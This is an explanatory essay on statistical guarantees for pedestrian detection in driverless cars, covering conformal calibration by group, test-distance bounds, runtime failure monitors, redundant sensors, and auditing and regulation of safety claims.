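A conformal guarantee is an average in two ways. First, it averages over possible calibration sets. The 99 pedestrians in the example may happen to be easy to detect, which would make the threshold too high. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to bound the error rate for one fixed calibration set. In the example, where the target is 5%, this gives an upper bound of 9% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 pedestrians and the same target, the bound is 6.2%. *Perceive With Confidence* uses a bound of this kind, with 99% confidence. For a 1% target, 99 cases can be enough for the conformal guarantee while the zero-failure bound needs 299, because the conformal target holds only on average over calibration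 sets.

Second, the guarantee averages over the people the car will meet. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. More calibration data makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two groups.

Without assumptions about the data, the guarantee cannot hold in any useful form for every individual image, although that would be ideal. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman in work from the same period. The obstacle is that almost every image is unique. The calibration set contains no other example of exactly this child in exactly this light, and the detector could behave differently here than in every similar image. To guarantee 99% for each image separately, a method has to include each possible answer at least 99% of the time for almost every image, so it would report a possible pedestrian on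 nearly every stretch of empty road.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker promise is possible, covering every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases. There is a simple way to get it. If the overall miss rate is at most $\alpha\delta$, then for any such group

$$\alpha\delta \;\geq\; P(\text{miss}) \;\geq\; P(\text{miss and in the group}) \;\geq\; \delta \cdot P(\text{miss} \mid \text{in the group})$$

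so the miss rate within the group is at most $\alpha$. To promise a 1% miss rate for every group that makes up 1% of encounters, the detector needs an overall miss rate of 0.01%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take almost 30,000 cases without a miss. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that works for all data distributions can do essentially better than this crude approach.

These results rule out guarantees for individuals and for every conceivable group, but not guarantees for groups named in advance or guarantees that rest on further assumptions, such as that similar images get similar scores.

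### Calibrating each group separately

Vovk's solution for named groups is to calibrate each one on its own data, so that the ranking argument applies within each group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition from later work, which weights each error by a function of the case. If the function is 1 for children and 0 for everyone else, the condition sets the error rate for children. Several functions can cover overlapping groups.

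Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of calibrating a detector separately for each kind of weather. They set the threshold of an existing detector, YOLOv8x, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, including vehicles and two-wheelers as well as people. On 889 photographs of traffic in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

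Limiting missed objects at night led to many more false alarms. In a large collection of American driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate calibration brought this back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At 10 frames a second, that is at least 430 false alarms every second, far too many for a braking system. No threshold could have met a much stricter target, because calibration can only choose among the boxes that a detector proposes, and this detector proposed no usable box for 11% to 18% of objects.

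Taylor and colleagues also found that separate thresholds require the car to know the weather, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. Separate thresholds for groups of people have a more basic problem, because a car can measure the light before it runs the detector but can't know the age of a person it has not detected. If children need a threshold of 0.12 and adults 0.30, the car has to use 0.12 for any box that might contain a child and accept the extra false alarms.

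Every group also needs its own calibration data. A 1% conformal target for 72 groups takes at least $72 \times 99 = 7{,}128$ images, with no misses in any of them.

### Test miles

The zero-failure bound also works for distance. If dangerous events occur at random at a rate of $A$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $\tau$ kilometres without one is $e^{-A\tau}$. Setting this equal to the accepted error probability $\alpha$ gives the formula that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448:

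$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that unnecessary braking occurs no more than once per 2 million km requires about 6 million km of driving without an occurrence. The standard's example uses a lower confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give that level as 67% and calculate that 99% confidence would require 4.6 times the distance, but a factor of 4.6 corresponds to a starting level of 63%.

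Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) is the classic estimate of how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, if that rate is similar to the human one.

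Waymo's fleet had driven more than 270 million miles by June 2026, so the first distance is now achievable. But the fleet could drive that far only because it was already carrying passengers, and its software changed along the way. The estimate also covers all deaths. If one in six of those killed were a pedestrian, the distance for pedestrian deaths alone would be 1.65 billion miles. If one in a hundred of those pedestrians were a child killed at night, the distance for such deaths would be 165 billion miles.

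### Splitting the risk to test less

Betschinske and colleagues review ways to reduce the distance. The one most relevant to detectors splits the rate of dangerous behaviour into two factors:

$$\text{dangerous misses per km} = \text{encounters per km} \times P(\text{dangerous miss} \mid \text{encounter})$$

Suppose the limit is one dangerous miss per 10 million km. Testing this directly takes 30 million km without a dangerous miss. Alternatively, engineers can first count how often a person steps into the car's path. If they count 80 such encounters in 100,000 km, the true rate is below one per 1,000 km with 97.5% confidence. To meet the limit, the detector must then fail dangerously in at most one encounter in 10,000. Showing that with 97.5% confidence takes about 36,900 encounters without a dangerous failure. The two error probabilities add up to 5%, so the combined claim holds with 95%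 confidence.

Collecting 36,900 encounters on the road, at one per 1,000 km, would take about 37 million km of driving, more than the direct test. Splitting the risk saves effort only if engineers can get the encounters with less effort than on the road, such as from a test track, a simulator or existing recordings. They then have to show that these encounters are as varied and difficult as real ones.

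Another split accounts for misses that injure no one. If one miss in ten leads to an injury, the permitted rate of misses is ten times the permitted rate of injuries, and the test distance falls by the same factor. But an injury rate per miss averaged mostly over adults may be wrong for children, who could be less able to jump clear. Betschinske and colleagues also warn that such factors often lack confidence levels and can depend on the system.

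Changing the statistical method reduces the required test distance less than it may seem to. A sequential test lets engineers continue after a failure without starting again, but it shortens the minimum distance at 99% confidence only if they accept a chance of more than 92% of failing a system that is good enough to pass. A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. The widely used Jeffreys prior shortens the distance for 95% confidence by 36% compared with a flat prior, but only because it gives more weight to very low failure rates before any testing. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior unless there is an agreed way to include earlier knowledge.

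Extreme value analysis estimates the rate of collisions from near misses, which are far more common. In published studies, its estimates were consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving, but the results depended heavily on how researchers measured near misses. The method also assumes that near misses and collisions follow the same pattern. A detector that works well for almost everyone but never detects people in a certain coat may produce few near misses before the first collision. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace driving on real roads.

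### When conditions change

All these bounds assume future cases come from the same mix as the tested ones. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of people by day and 5.5% at night, and 10% of the test encounters were at night. Its average miss rate is 1%. If a delivery company uses a car with this detector on a route where 40% of encounters are at night, the average rises to 2.5%, although the detector has not changed. Engineers who have a bound for each slice can recalculate the average for any new mix, which is a practical reason to test by slice.

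Without slice results, only a general bound is available. If the probability of every set of cases differs by at most $d$ between the old mix and the new one, the miss rate can rise by at most $d$. The smallest such $d$ is called the total variation distance. In this example it is 0.3, so the guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 31%. Taylor and colleagues note that the corresponding penalty for conformal methods is unknown in practice, because nobody can measure the distance to conditions that have not yet occurred.

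Reweighting also can't help when people within a slice start to look different, for example because of a new style of clothing. Calibration can fail in a new setting too. Taylor and colleagues trained a model on American driving images to estimate the probability that each box contained a real object. In the photographs of fog, 17% of the boxes to which it gave a probability of about 9% did contain one. A threshold based on those probabilities would discard more real objects than its designer intended.

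### Conditions nobody has sampled

A rare condition can easily be absent from a large test. If one encounter in 10,000 involves someone crouching in the road to tie a shoelace, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random encounters include no such person. Betschinske and colleagues describe Hauer and colleagues' method for calculating this kind of probability for driving scenarios.

The Good–Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, goes further and estimates the total share of future cases that will belong to types not yet seen. It is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases:

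$$\text{unseen share} \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

If we remove one case from the data, its type is missing from the rest exactly when that type occurred only once. The share of such cases is therefore a good guide to how likely the next case is to be of a new type.

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 test encounters by age, light, clothing, posture and what hides the person, and 120 of the types occur only once. About 1.2% of future encounters will then be of a type that the test did not include. If the engineers know nothing about how the detector handles new types, they have to allow for a miss in every such encounter. These assumed misses alone would exceed a 1% limit, even if the detector missed nobody in the test. A second sample can check the estimate. If none of the next 299 encounters is of a new type, then new types make up less than 1% of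 encounters, with 95% confidence.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers define the types. If they record only age and light, they will soon have seen every type, and the estimate falls to zero. If they also record the exact colour of every garment, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The types need to separate cases the detector handles differently, but engineers often don't yet know which cases those are. Before IIHS's clothing test, a team that hadn't recorded reflective strips would have had no reason to count them as a separate type. The estimate also doesn't apply to places where the test cars never drove. After ten million encounters in sunny cities, it would be close to zero even though none of them involved a child in snow.

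## Runtime monitors and independent sensors

A statistical bound applies to conditions like those in the test, but a car will sometimes meet others. A runtime monitor checks whether the car's pedestrian detector is still reliable while the car is driving. If the monitor raises an alarm in time, the car can slow down even though the detector has found nobody. An independent sensor can also prompt the car to slow down by detecting a solid object in its way.

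### Why misses are hard to notice

When a detector marks a lamp post as a person, a monitor can examine the false box. A missed person sometimes leaves a trace, such as a box with a score just below the threshold, but Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that a miss may leave no candidate detection at all. The detector's output is then the same as on an empty road.

The simplest monitors check for low confidence scores, so they can react only to misses that show up in those scores. Others check the detector's activations, the intermediate values a neural network computes between the image and the boxes, which can be unusual even when the output looks normal. Some monitors learn what the activations look like when the detector is right and raise an alarm when they differ. To build others, engineers run the detector on labelled images, mark each image in which it missed someone,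 and train a second model to predict the marks.

A monitor can also compare successive frames and raise an alarm when an object vanishes or its label keeps changing. This check could have flagged the woman in the Tempe crash, since Uber's system relabelled her several times in four seconds. The check can't help with a person the detector has never reported, because missing someone in every frame creates no inconsistency between frames.

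Comparing sensors can reveal a pedestrian that the camera's detector missed, since a lidar may record a solid object where the detector reports nothing. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that checking for missed objects requires a redundant sensor source. It also notes that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors.

### Monitors that learn from misses

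*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) proposes a monitor that compares the detector YOLOv8 with DINO, a model that learned general visual features from unlabelled images. The monitor turns each model's activations into a vector of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two vectors. During training, it learned to make the angle small when YOLOv8 had found everyone in the image and large when YOLOv8 had missed someone.

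The researchers tested the monitor on 2,693 photographs from COCO and on six sets of unusual images, such as cartoons, paintings and scenes in bad weather. They set its threshold on ordinary photographs so that it would reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. The table shows YOLOv8's percentage recall for people in the images each monitor accepted.

| Images | No monitor | Best competing monitor | Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor |
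|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3 | 69.1 | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Average of the six unusual sets | 29.1 | 32.8 | 34.2 |

The monitor did much better than its competitors on ordinary photographs, but in bad weather it raised recall by only 5 points. The paper's conclusion gives 85% recall for unfamiliar kinds of image as well, which contradicts the 34.2% in its results.

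Recall among accepted images can be misleading, because a monitor can raise it by rejecting crowded scenes that a car would still have to drive through. A more useful figure is the share of all misses that the monitor flags. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images their monitor rejected, so this share can't be calculated exactly, but their results set a lower limit on it. Without the monitor, the detector missed 35.7% of people in ordinary photographs. In the accepted images it missed 15.5%, so the unflagged misses can't exceed 15.5% of all people, and the monitor must have flagged at least about 57% of the misses. The same calculation for bad weather gives a lower limit of only 16%. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes significant extra computation, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

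TRIM monitors a lidar detector called CenterPoint. It summarizes CenterPoint's activations for each frame with simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, and feeds the summaries from four successive frames into a small neural network. The network estimates whether CenterPoint is missing any road user up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side.

Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, of which 15% contained a miss. They scored each monitor by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random frame with a miss a higher alarm score than a random frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The last column shows the share of frames without a miss that the monitor flags when it is set to flag 95% of the frames with a miss.

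| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when flagging 95% of frames with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from activations in error-free frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained on activations, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained on activations, four frames (TRIM) | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence check did worse than guessing. Frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so they are more likely to include one with a high score. TRIM did better, but to flag 95% of the frames with misses, it would raise an alarm in 79% of all frames, and only 18% of those alarms would be correct. If it flagged only half of the frames with misses, it would still give a false alarm in 24% of the frames without them. The researchers present it as a signal that takes little compute and can be combined with other evidence, since its false-alarm rate is too high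 to use it alone.

A version of the monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. This could mean that the activations give early warning, or only that a detector that misses someone now often misses them again half a second later.

Confidence checks did better on camera images. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested them with two detectors on two driving datasets and found AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. Their own monitor, which combines activations from four depths of the network, scored between 0.72 and 0.91. At best, it failed to flag 3.1% of the BDD100K frames in which Faster R-CNN had missed something. But its AUROC there was 0.72, which implies that it gave false alarms in at least 26% of the other frames.

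A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good alarm threshold. With the DETR detector on the KITTI dataset, Keser and Knoll's monitor had the highest AUROC but failed to flag 21% of the frames that contained a missed detection. A monitor that used only the network's last layer failed to flag 6%.

### What an alarm gains and costs

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three measures that make the cost of false alarms visible. Each is a share of all images:

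- **Safety gain:** the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the model is right but the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, so a monitor can only move errors from one to the other.

The researchers applied these measures to three monitors for a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned range for an approach. The second rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges. The third checks for unusual activations in the detector. The table shows their results on 2,212 simulated images, in percent. The last column can be calculated from the others.

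| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, but mostly by rejecting many images. They rejected 41% of images for a safety gain of 9.7%, while rejecting the same share at random would have gained 8.2%. On the images the monitors accepted, the detector was still wrong almost as often as it was without them. The activation monitor was the most selective, with almost twice the safety gain of rejecting the same number of images at random. The position check is still worth having, because an aircraft outside its planned approach should not rely on the detector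 even when the detector is right.

Dario and colleagues repeated the test with artificially degraded images. The activation monitor flagged 20% of the detector's errors on the original images and 34% in very strong brightness. Its lowest rate, 6%, was in heavy noise, where the detector also performed worst and was wrong in 82% of images. The image-statistics monitor flagged every error in heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image. Such a monitor can respond to camera noise but is unlikely to respond to a child in an otherwise ordinary picture.

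### Monitors in the worst slice

The catch rate of a monitor is the share of the detector's misses that it flags. If the detector misses a share $m_g$ of the people in slice $g$, and the monitor's catch rate there is $c_g$, the residual miss rate is

$$r_g = m_g(1 - c_g)$$

An average catch rate, like average recall, can hide a poor result in one slice. The next table shows the invented test with an overall recall of 94.4%, scaled up tenfold, with a monitor that flags 90% of all misses.

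| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed | Flagged | Missed without an alarm | Residual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults by day | 8,000 | 240 | 231 (96%) | 9 | 0.1% |
| Adults at night | 1,500 | 210 | 198 (94%) | 12 | 0.8% |
| Children by day | 400 | 60 | 55 (92%) | 5 | 1.3% |
| Children at night | 100 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 560 | 504 (90%) | 56 | 0.56% |

Counting only misses without an alarm, the monitor reduces the overall miss rate from 5.6% to 0.56%, but the rate for children at night falls only from 50% to 30%. The ratio of the miss rate for children at night to the rate for adults by day therefore rises from about 17 to about 270. Children at night are 1% of the pedestrians but account for more than half of the remaining misses.

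A pattern like this is plausible because the monitor often shares the detector's weaknesses. DINO receives the same image as YOLOv8, so if a child barely stands out from the background, both models have little information about the child. TRIM uses CenterPoint's own activations. If children at night are rare in the detector's training data, they will probably also be rare in the data for a monitor trained on past misses.

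No published study appears to compare how often a monitor catches a detector's failures to detect children versus adults, or people with different skin tones or clothing. The closest evidence is the landing study's results for different kinds of image degradation. Zimmermann and colleagues advise users to evaluate their monitor across demographic groups but did not do so themselves.

Such a study would need many misses in each slice. In the benchmark study described earlier, Faster R-CNN missed only 24 children at night. Even if a monitor had flagged all 24, it could still fail to flag up to 12% of such misses (95% upper bound).

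### Limiting false alarms over a whole drive

If a monitor checks ten frames a second and has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame, there is a 99.8% chance of at least one false alarm within a minute. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead limit the chance of any false alarm over a whole run, however often the monitor checks.

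Their monitor tests a barrier certificate, a safety proof based on a function $B$ of the system's state. For the proof to hold, $B$ must not rise on average as the system moves. The monitor starts with an evidence score $M_0 = 1$ and updates it after each step:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\left(1 + \lambda_t(B_{t+1} - B_t)\right)$$

This works like a series of bets that $B$ will rise. The monitor must set the size of each bet, $\lambda_t$, before the step. If the certificate is valid, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that $M$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the monitor raises an alarm when $M$ reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm during the entire run is therefore at most 5%.

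The same approach could test a claim about a detector. In an invented example, a developer claims that the detector reports at most 1% of pedestrians too late, and the car later checks its record of each encounter. A late report multiplies the evidence by 10.9 and a timely one by 0.9, so the average factor is 1 when 1% of reports are late. Two late reports in the first 18 encounters push the evidence above 20 and trigger an alarm. The alarm would reveal that the detector has become less reliable, but too late to help the two pedestrians. The check would also miss anyone the detector never reports, unless another sensor records them.

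Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on a robot arm with a learned controller. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands. When the monitor raised an alarm, the motors stopped and the joints locked. The arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of 180 faulty runs without the monitor and 11% with it. In some runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up. To get earlier alarms, the researchers used a setting that raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the 10% limit, the arm left the workspace in 22% of runs.

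The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The test also relies on the states it receives. If the car computes $B$ from the object list and the detector misses a pedestrian, $B$ can stay low as the car approaches that person.

### Detecting an obstacle without recognizing it

A car can avoid hitting a child without classifying it as a child. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact in a safety check that doesn't rely on a neural network. While the car's main system drives as usual, a geometric algorithm searches the lidar data for obstacles. If it finds one that the main system has not reported and that the car might hit, the car brakes.

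The algorithm compares neighbouring points in each vertical column of lidar beams. On a flat road, each higher beam lands a little farther away, so a line between two neighbouring points is nearly level. If the beams hit something upright, the line becomes steep. The algorithm marks an obstacle when the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. A child's age or coat colour therefore matters only if it affects where the beams hit or whether they return.

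This simplicity lets Bansal and colleagues prove which obstacles the algorithm separates from the ground. For the lidar in Waymo's public data, the minimum height was below 0.5 m at every distance up to 75 m, so a child 1.1 m tall is well above it. If $D$ is the distance available for stopping, $a$ the braking rate and $L$ the delay before braking, the highest safe speed is

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

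For the simulator's coarser lidar, the researchers calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for an obstacle 0.75 m high, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m. They assumed a delay of only 0.01 s. With the 0.5 s delay of the earlier examples, the limit would be about 52 km/h.

They then deleted a stationary vehicle from the main system's object list to see whether the safety check would prevent a collision. Below 64 km/h, the car with the safety check had the same results as a car that braked from the start of the run. Above that speed, it crashed more often than the car that braked from the start.

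The algorithm also did well on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car might have hit. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the algorithm had split into several boxes, leaving no real misses. The same obstacles appear in many frames, so this is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent successes would be. If each scene counts as one case, 16 successes give a 95% upper bound of 17% on the share of scenes with a miss. The results also combine pedestrians with vehicles and other obstacles.

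The guarantee has several limits that matter for pedestrians:

- It covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. The car also brakes for a child running into its path, but without a guarantee of stopping in time.
- The beams have to return. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100, which would reduce 75 m to 75 cm.
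- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. This excludes anything within 6.7 m of the main lidar in Waymo's data, though extra sensors could cover that area.
- The proof covers the separation of obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that filter out noise and draw boxes.

The check also stops intervening once the main system has reported the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one motivation for their work, but Uber's system had an object listed at the woman's position until impact. The check would probably not have braked for her, because the system's failure was in how it labeled her and predicted her path.

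### When two sensors miss the same person

If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in only 0.25% of encounters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this reasoning to reduce testing. They estimate that checking a complete system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. But if a dangerous miss requires two independent sensors to fail in the same hour, each can fail once in about 32,000 hours and both will fail together only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each sensor against this much weaker requirement.

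The argument breaks down if both sensors have trouble in the same conditions. In the following invented example, their misses are independent within each kind of weather:

| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Fog or heavy rain | 10% | 41% | 41% | 16.8% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 5% | 1.7% |

The true rate of double misses is almost seven times the 0.25% calculated from the averages, and in bad weather both sensors miss one pedestrian in six. A pedestrian's size could have a similar effect, because a small child at a distance covers few camera pixels and returns few lidar points.

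Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors are still nearly independent because a camera would miss real objects, while a lidar would report false ones when its beams reflect off particles in the air. But Bansal and colleagues' estimates suggest that fog also makes a lidar miss distant objects. Radar works better in bad weather, so combining a camera with radar is more promising than combining it with lidar, at least in fog.

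Redundancy can also fail because of problems outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that if the alignment between sensors is wrong, their data no longer match in space, even though each sensor appears to work. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them.

Even different inputs do not guarantee independent errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions and concluded that independence should not be assumed. The result doesn't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more from one another than two views of a digit do.

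Engineers can check independence by running the detectors separately on the same scenes. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this with a camera detector and a lidar detector, and sorts labelled objects by whether both, only one or neither found them. If each detector misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians and the misses are independent, both should miss only two or three of the same people. If both miss 15, the assumption of independence is wrong. Engineers should repeat the count within each slice, because they need the true rate of double misses for each one. The count would omit anyone the human annotators also overlooked.

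### Slowing, stopping or handing over

An alarm is useful only if the system's response to it is safer than ignoring it. SMIRK's response was less safe for pedestrians, because the car did not brake for anyone its familiarity check rejected.

Slowing down is the mildest response. It suits alarms that don't show where the missed person is, such as those from TRIM or Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes 2.8 seconds and 31 m, so the monitor has to react to dusk or fog before a child steps out 20 m ahead. At 30 km/h, each kilometre takes 48 seconds longer than at 50. If TRIM raised alarms in 79% of frames, the car would drive slowly most of the time, and a permanently lower speed limit would be simpler and safer.

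Full braking makes more sense when the monitor gives the obstacle's position, as Perception Simplex does. Its main danger is a rear-end collision after a false alarm. Uber tried to limit false alarms by delaying its response for a second, which in Tempe used up the time left for braking. Stopping also prevents the system from doing its job. In the robot-arm experiment, stopping reduced completed tasks only from 12 to 10 out of 180, but the faults had already ruined most of the runs.

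*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system whose only response is a full stop can perform poorly even when the main system has made no error. In the paper's design, the safety layer first sends the planner the limits it would enforce, and the planner might then plan a path around the obstacle. The car carries out the new plan only if the safety layer can verify it, and otherwise brakes. The paper proves that this always produces a safe action if the verification is sound and the car starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

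Their design also lets the safety layer use lane markings from a neural network, as long as the lane detector and the obstacle detector don't use each other's output. This separation doesn't make the detectors' errors statistically independent. If both use the same camera, low sun could blind both at the same time.

Handing over to a driver requires the least hardware but takes the most time. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene covers 69 m before reacting. Drivers would also learn to ignore the warning if false alarms were frequent. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it must be able to slow down or stop by itself. With AEB, the driver is already in control, and a monitor can only warn that pedestrian braking may not work. The driver then has to notice the pedestrian unaided, often in the same darkness or glare that triggered the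 warning.

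## Auditing the claim before and after release

A company that claims its driverless car stops for children at night is relying on a detector, a monitor and a limit on the car's speed. An auditor has to check all three together because how well each must perform depends on the others. A monitor that catches few of the children the detector misses may be acceptable if the car drives slowly enough, and the car may be allowed to go faster if the detector almost never reports a child late.

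### What an auditor needs to see

For each safety constraint, the company should state what the detector must do and show how often it does it. The row below is an example with invented results. Its constraint is that the car must stop before reaching anyone standing in the lane. With the response time and braking from the earlier examples, the car needs about 14 m to stop from 40 km/h. The company allows the car to get neither a timely report nor an alarm in at most 1% of encounters. Brackets show 95% intervals.

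| Slice | Detection assumption | Children reported in time | Misses the monitor flagged in time | Missed without an alarm | Rule for restricting operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children at night, unlit road, 40 km/h | Report at 15 m or more in 99% of encounters | 588 of 600: 98.0% (96.5–98.9%) | 3 of 12: 25% (9–53%) | 9 of 600: 1.5% (0.8–2.8%) | At most 30 km/h on unlit roads at night |

The car fails at 40 km/h, so the speed limit applies. The company then needs a second row for 30 km/h, at which the detector must report the child by the time the car is about 9 m away. If it reports 599 of the 600 children by then, the upper end of the interval for the rate of late reports is 0.9%, and the car passes even without the monitor.

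Recall in this row counts encounters, not frames. The monitor's result is the least certain figure, because the detector missed only 12 children.

The auditor also has to know where the 600 encounters came from and which software version the company tested. AMLAS, the process behind the safety case for SMIRK, requires test data that had no influence on training. Borg and colleagues add that the formula a team uses to choose among candidate detectors involves trade-offs. A formula that penalizes false alarms heavily will favour a detector that misses more people, so the auditor should ask for the formula too.

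A rule for restricting operation needs a condition that the car can detect, a new limit, and the evidence the company must have before lifting that limit. Waymo has used such restrictions for problems unrelated to pedestrians. According to NHTSA (2026), it tightened its cars' weather limits after finding that they could drive into standing water on faster roads, and kept working on a permanent remedy. A recall report published by NHTSA (2026) says that Waymo also restricted freeway driving because of problems around construction zones, began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and started returning to freeways on 25 June. By late November the cars were off the freeways again. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports a new recall after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. An auditor should therefore examine the decision to lift a restriction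 as closely as the decision to impose it.

### Who can check it

Few people outside the company could fill in the row above. Access depends on how a country or company organizes the checking:

| Route | Who judges | Access to data and models | What it can establish about children at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case under UL 4600 | The company and an independent assessor | Potentially everything, under confidentiality | Every figure in the row |
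| Type approval | A public authority, before sale | The company's file, plus tests the authority runs or witnesses | Any figure the authority demands |
| Self-certification | The company | The regulator can buy cars, and can demand records later | Whether the car passes the legal tests |
| Outside testing | Groups such as AAA and IIHS | A car, but no model or logs | Whether the car hits a particular dummy |

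UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a structured argument that the product is safe, evidence for each step, an independent assessment, and indicators that the company tracks while the product is in use. It sets no minimum recall. An assessor can follow the argument down to the data, but the public usually has to trust the assessor because companies keep most safety cases confidential. Borg and colleagues, however, released SMIRK and its safety case under an open licence, so outsiders could see that the miss rate for the road worker was above the limit.

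Under type approval, a carmaker can't sell a model until an authority has approved it. This gives the authority leverage to demand results by slice, though it needs staff who know which slices to ask about.

US carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards such as FMVSS 127, whose track tests don't measure a detector's recall. NHTSA usually gets detailed data only after something has gone wrong. For example, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) as part of an investigation that began with a media report of one car passing a school bus.

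Outside testers have the least access but are the most independent. They can choose clothing or lighting that the carmaker didn't expect, as IIHS did with reflective strips.

### What regulators ask for

None of the four main sets of rules clearly requires a company to report its detector's recall for children at night.

| Rules | Results by group of people | By light | By speed |
|---|---|---|---|
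| UN Regulation No. 185 | None in the official summaries | Depends on the operational design domain | Depends on the operational design domain |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No | Depends on the operational design domain | Some tests at set speeds |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not in the Act | Not in the Act | Not in the Act |
| US Standing General Order 2021-01 | No | Yes, for each reported crash | Yes, for each reported crash |

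The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* said January 2027, which better fits the six months that UN procedure gives countries to object to a new regulation.

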